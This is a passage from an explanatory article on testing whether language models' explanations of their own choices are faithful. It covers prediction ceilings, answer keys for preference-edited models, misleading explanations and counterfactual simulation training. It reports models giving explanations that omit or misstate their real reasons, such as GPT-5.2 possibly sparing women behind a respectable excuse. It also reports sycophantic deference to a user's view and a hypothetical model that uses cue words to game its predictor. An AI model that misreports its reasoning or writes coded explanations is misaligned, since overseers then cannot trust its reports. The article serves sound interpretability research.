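If a model picks the sunny flat seven times out of ten, nobody can predict its choice correctly more than 70% of the time on average. To find the best possible score, the experimenter has the edited model make every held-out choice many times. If it picks flat A on item $i$ with probability $p_i$, the highest accuracy any predictor can expect over $n$ items is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\; 1-p_i).$$

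Suppose the model always makes the same choice on 70 of the 100 diagnostic items, makes its usual choice 90% of the time on another 20, and makes it only 60% of the time on the last 10. The ceiling is then 70 + 18 + 6, or 94 correct guesses. If explanations raise the predictor's score from 30 to 66, the NSG is .51, but the highest possible NSG is 64/70, or .91. The explanations provided 56% of the possible improvement.

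With few repeats, this calculation overestimates the ceiling. If a model picks between two answers with equal probability, one of them will still come up at least twice in three tries. Its "usual" answer will therefore appear to make up 75% of its choices on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. The experimenter can avoid this by using half the repeats to find the usual answer and the other half to count how often the model gives it.

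Mayne and colleagues calculated NSG ceilings of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, both unedited models. Each model's explanations achieved roughly 35%. Predictors given Qwen's explanations were wrong on 18.6% of items, and even a perfect predictor would have been wrong on about 6.4%. For Gemma, the figures are 18.9% and 2.6%. Inconsistency could therefore account for about a third of the errors with Qwen and a seventh with Gemma.

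Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a single run is not definitive evidence about an explanation, because the same prompt can produce a different answer and a different explanation each time a model runs. They add that tiny changes to a prompt, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer, and that researchers should measure this separately. Theirs is an opinion paper without new experiments.

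The objection is strongest when someone judges one explanation by one later choice. It matters less for an average over hundreds of items, where chance answers lower the score by an amount that can be read from the ceiling. Setting a model's sampling temperature to 0, as Plunkett and colleagues did, makes it give its most likely answer and removes most of the variation between runs. Wording can still affect the answer, so the experimenter should also repeat some items with trivial changes to the text. If removing a comma changes which flat the model chooses, an explanation based on light and noise couldn't have predicted that change.

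Explanations also need to be sampled more than once. If the edited model explains the same choice five times, and the predictor predicts flat A from three of the explanations and flat B from the other two, the score for any one explanation is partly luck.

### An incomplete edit, a weak predictor or a vague explanation

Atkinson and colleagues calculated two correlations, one between the model's choices and the target preferences and one between its reports and its choices. Together, these separate an incomplete edit from an inaccurate report. A model that learned only half of its new preferences but describes its actual preferences correctly will score low on the first and high on the second. The experimenter can calculate the first correlation before showing any explanation to a predictor.

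An incomplete edit can lower the simulatability gain even when the explanations are accurate. If the model still chooses as it did before the edit on half of the supposedly diagnostic items, a predictor can guess many of those choices from common sense alone, so the explanations improve its accuracy less.

To check for a weak predictor, the experimenter can give it the weights estimated from the edited model's choices, as described earlier. It's worth doing this twice, once with the numbers and once with the same weights in ordinary sentences. A predictor that succeeds with "70, −40 and 10" but fails with "I care most about daylight and prefer a busy street" can do the arithmetic but has trouble turning prose into a choice. Better explanations from the edited model might not help it.

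A vague explanation changes few of the predictor's guesses. Suppose the predictor changes only 4 of its 100 guesses after reading the edited model's explanations, but 60 after reading an accurate description of the weights. The explanations then probably contained little that the predictor could use. The experimenter can ask the model again, this time for the direction and strength of each preference. If the predictor then changes many guesses and most of the changes are correct, the model could describe its preferences but hadn't done so when asked a general question.

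The edit might also have made the model worse at explaining in general. A model that has just trained on thousands of one-letter answers may write shorter or emptier explanations about every subject. Some indirect evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Mayne and colleagues found that the NSG rose overall during the later stages, which turn a model that continues text into an assistant. But it fell when the developers trained one branch on an additional set of example answers, written without extended reasoning. An experimenter can check for such damage by having the model explain choices that the edit shouldn't have affected, such as which of two holidays to take, and comparing the score before and after the edit.

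### Checking the guesses against three answer keys

The explanation may be clear and specific but describe the preferences the model had before the edit. To detect this, the experimenter scores the same guesses three times, against the edited model's choices, the choices the target preferences call for, and the unedited model's choices.

On a diagnostic item with two flats, the target and the unedited model call for different flats, so every guess matches one or the other. (The experimenter should drop any item on which the unedited model doesn't choose as its estimated weights imply.) Suppose the predictor's guesses match the unedited model's choices 85% of the time, and the edited model follows the target 90% of the time. The guesses then match the target 15% of the time, and the edited model still makes the old choice 10% of the time. If these departures are independent of each other,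 the guesses match the edited model's actual choices

$$0.15 \times 0.90 + 0.85 \times 0.10 = 0.22,$$

or 22% of the time. Without the assumption of independence, the figure could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, so it would be low in any case.

A predictor that ignores the explanation and relies on common sense will also tend to match the unedited model, so the experimenter has to compare these guesses with the ones the predictor made without the explanation. In the earlier example, the predictor got 30 of the 100 diagnostic items right without explanations. If the edited model follows the target 90% of the time, the same calculation implies that about 75% of those guesses matched the unedited model's choices. A rise from 75% to 85% means the explanations moved the predictor towards the old preferences. If the figure stays at 75%, the explanations were probably vague or the predictor ignored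 them.

On the other held-out items, the old and new preferences favour the same flat. These items help to distinguish an explanation of the old preferences from an invented one, because only the former still leads to correct guesses on them. For example, both the unedited and target weights favour a flat that gets five more hours of light, is two points noisier and has 60 more square metres. A reader who believes that the model mainly favours large, quiet flats will correctly guess that one, while a reader who believes that it mainly favours small flats will guess the other.

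The table shows the expected agreement for three kinds of explanation. The calculations assume that the edited model follows the target preferences 90% of the time, that a predictor given an explanation of the old or target preferences predicts the choice that fits those preferences 85% of the time, and that errors are independent.

| Preferences in the explanation | Diagnostic: matches unedited model | Diagnostic: matches target | Diagnostic: matches actual choice | Other items: matches actual choice |
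|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 15% | 22% | 78% |
| Target | 15% | 85% | 78% | 78% |
| Unrelated to either | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The three keys also help after an incomplete edit. Suppose the edited model follows the target on only 55% of the diagnostic items. If the predictor's guesses match the target 90% of the time but the actual choices only 54% of the time, the explanation describes the trainers' goal rather than the model's behavior. If the guesses match the target 55% of the time and the actual choices 85% of the time, the explanation is good. It must have helped the predictor work out which choices the edit had changed, because if the predictor and the model had departed from the target independently, the guesses would have matched the actual choices on only about half of the items.

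### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Ordinary models sometimes give misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model.

These rates are much too high to be coincidence. The predictors given GPT-5.2's explanations were wrong about 18% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together in about 2 cases out of 10,000.

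However, the explanation may not be why all five predictors guessed wrong. The definition doesn't require any of them to have guessed right before reading it, so they might have got some of these items wrong anyway. On other items, the model may have given an unusual answer by chance. Qwen3-32B had highly misleading explanations in 7.4% of cases, and the ceiling implies that about 6.4% of its answers were not its usual ones. Such an answer could easily surprise all five predictors even if the explanation described the model well. An experimenter should count an explanation as misleading only if it changed correct guesses into wrong ones and the model makes the surprising choice repeatedly.

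In the dilemma from the beginning, GPT-5.2 kept the car on course when that killed four men, but swerved after the researchers swapped the sexes. Both choices spared the women, though its explanation never gave that as a reason.

GPT-5.2 may have been protecting women and giving a respectable excuse, especially as Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices. But each model answered each version only once, and the researchers picked this example because it was striking. A model that had no preference and chose at random would also change its answer half the time. Running each version fifty times would settle whether the change came from a preference or from chance.

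Mayne and colleagues call the GPT-5.2 case a *spurious attribution*, in which an explanation cites a reason that didn't determine the choice. In one example of a *critical omission*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the woman was Black and divorced but otherwise the same, it predicted that she earned less. Its explanation had mentioned the pay gap between men and women but not race or marital status. Both details changed at once, so we can't tell from this example which of them mattered.

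Despite these examples, misleading explanations seemed to reflect hidden social bias less than the models' general trouble describing how they used information relevant to the task. The researchers compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature changed and when it didn't. In the income questions, changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. The largest effect they highlight was in the breast cancer questions, where explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the patient's radiation therapy changed.

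The same comparison can locate a mistake in an edited model's explanation. Suppose all the predictors are wrong on 24% of the items where noise decides the choice, but only 6% of the others. The explanation is then probably wrong about noise, and the experimenter can compare its account of noise with the weight estimated from the model's choices.

A model's low confidence in an answer may also be a sign that its explanation will be less useful for predicting its choices. Mayne and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in its answer. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. The larger proprietary models followed this pattern fairly consistently, but the smaller open ones didn't. Most models rarely reported low confidence.

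### Training a model to report its weights

If the checks suggest that the explanations are the problem, developers can try to train the model to give better ones. Plunkett and colleagues did this for numerical reports in their second experiment. They took models already trained to choose for 100 characters and trained them further on examples of correct reports for 50 of those characters. Each example paired a question about how heavily the model weighted the five attributes with the target weights as the answer. They then tested the models on the other 50 characters, for whom the models had learned preferences but seen no reports. They repeated the experiment with the two halves swapped and averaged the results.

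The correlation between reported weights and those estimated from choices rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o mini. By the formula in the previous section, someone predicting choices from the reports alone would go from being right about 68% of the time to 77% for GPT-4o, and from 67% to 77% for GPT-4o mini.

The researchers trained the models to report the target weights even though the edit had not instilled them perfectly. They did so because a model's departures from the target probably reflect common sense. If the correct reports had included these departures, the models might have improved just by learning to report common-sense leanings. But using the target weights made the training examples slightly wrong about what the models did, and a developer who did the same after a poor edit would be training the model to misdescribe itself.

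The third experiment tested whether the improvement carried over to preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, each choosing a new kind of product, so the choices depended on the model's own preferences, for example about which cereal Jean Valjean would like. They estimated the weights from 100 choices per character. After the models were trained on reports for all the original characters, the correlation between reports and choices rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini.

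This is encouraging, because developers will usually want explanations of preferences they didn't choose. But the models may have learned something simpler than how to examine their own preferences, such as how to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly, or how to report the weights a typical reader would expect for Jean Valjean. Those expected weights would be accurate whenever the model's choices followed the same expectations. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect at all. A useful control would be to train GPT-4o mini to report GPT-4o's weights, since in the CHIVE experiments another model learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did.

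It is also unknown whether training on numerical reports improves prose explanations. An experimenter could test this by giving a predictor the model's prose explanations from before and after the training.

### Training on the predictor's success

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses the prediction test as the training signal. The method (CST) doesn't require knowing the model's true preferences. The researchers applied it to the reasoning a model writes before its answer, mainly in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the largest Qwen3 model, neither of which had been preference-edited.

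In the main version, the researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model reasons and answers with the hint and again without it. A predictor reads the reasoning from the version with the hint and guesses the answer to the version without it. If the guess is right, that reasoning becomes a good example for training. If it is wrong, the reasoning becomes a bad example, and an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the predictor guesses correctly. The training then minimises

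$$-R\log p(\text{good example}) - 0.4\,R\log\bigl(1-p(\text{bad example})\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the reasoning and answer. The weight $R$ is larger for reasoning that changed the predictor's guess, for better or worse, than for reasoning that made no difference. The researchers repeat these steps for up to six rounds.

Accuracy is a poor measure of success here because most hints don't change the answer. Suppose a hint changes the answers to 20 of 100 questions. A predictor that never expects any change is right 80% of the time but is useless for finding the questions where the hint mattered. The researchers therefore use the *G-mean*:

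$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

*Recall* is the share of changed answers that the predictor detects, and *specificity* is the share of unchanged answers that it predicts will stay the same. The predictor that never predicts a change has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0. If another predictor detects 10 of the 20 changes and wrongly predicts a change in 8 of the other 80 answers, its accuracy is 82%, only slightly above the first predictor's 80%, but its G-mean is .67.

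On a broad test of academic knowledge, CST raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points (described as accuracy points in the study's abstract). Gains on four other datasets ranged from 31 to 48 points. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion and answered no, but its reasoning didn't indicate that her opinion had affected the answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit her view.

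Telling a model about the test also helped. When the Qwen model was told in its prompt that a predictor would use its reasoning to guess its answer to a related question, the G-mean rose by about 11 points, compared with about 36 from CST. This takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying on an edited model before any training.

CST helped much less on general questions, which a language model wrote by changing the original question in various ways. Predictor accuracy rose by about 2 points in the headline result but fell slightly on the academic test. On two of the four other datasets, predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to guess, even for a predictor that never saw the reasoning, rather than because the reasoning had improved.

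Training an edited model on explanations could also make its choices easier to predict without them. Suppose the predictor's score rises from 66 to 76 out of 100 with explanations, but from 30 to 50 without them. The explanations now add 26 correct guesses instead of 36. The training may have undone part of the edit, so that the model again makes choices most people would expect. To check this, the experimenter should estimate the model's weights again after training and repeat the guesses made without explanations.

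Hints against an answer were a particular problem. One such hint marked an option with the comment that it was incorrect and not for the language model to see. For the Qwen model, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one, although the researchers had trained the model on these hints and it fitted its training examples perfectly. They suspect the cause is language models' well-known difficulty with negation.

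It's unclear whether this applies to dislikes, which edits often instil. An experimenter could separately score the items where a dislike decides the choice, such as when the model rejects a bright flat because the street is too quiet. Otherwise, a good average score might hide that the model explains its likes much better than its dislikes.

### Why a trained model needs a new predictor and new items

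Training the edited model to help a predictor guess its choices favours any wording that makes that predictor guess correctly. Suppose the predictor tends to guess the larger flat when an explanation mentions "comfort". The edited model could learn to use the word when it would choose the larger flat and leave it out otherwise. The score would rise, but a person reading the explanations would learn nothing about how the model decides.

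There's no sign that CST produced such a code, and its examples after training are easy to understand. But the choice of predictor affected the training. When the researchers left out the rewriting step and relied on rewards alone, most predictors they tried led to weak results, and the model's reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words on average. To check that an improvement is real, an experimenter should score the trained model with a predictor from a different family that wasn't used in training, and preferably with some people too. If the new predictor gains much less than the old one, the model has partly learned to write for the old one.

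Developers can avoid this problem when training an edited model, because they can check its explanations against the weights estimated from its choices. They could train it on accurate descriptions of those weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did with target weights, and save every predictor for the final test.

New items are necessary because a model may learn to explain only the kinds of change it saw in training. With CST, training on hints didn't help with general questions, and training on general questions didn't help with hints. If the researchers had tested only new hints, where training on hints did help, they would have had no reason to suspect this. If an edited model was trained to explain choices where light competes with area, the experimenter should also test it on choices where light competes with noise, and then on hotel rooms or offices, provided the same preferences still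 guide its choices there.

A harder test is to edit the model again after it has learned to explain itself, using only examples of choices to move its preferences towards a new set of random weights. A model that has only learned what to say about its previous preferences will keep giving its old explanations, so the predictor's guesses will match the choices it made before this second edit. If the explanations change along with the choices, the explanation training has taught the model something it can apply to preferences that nobody has described to it.
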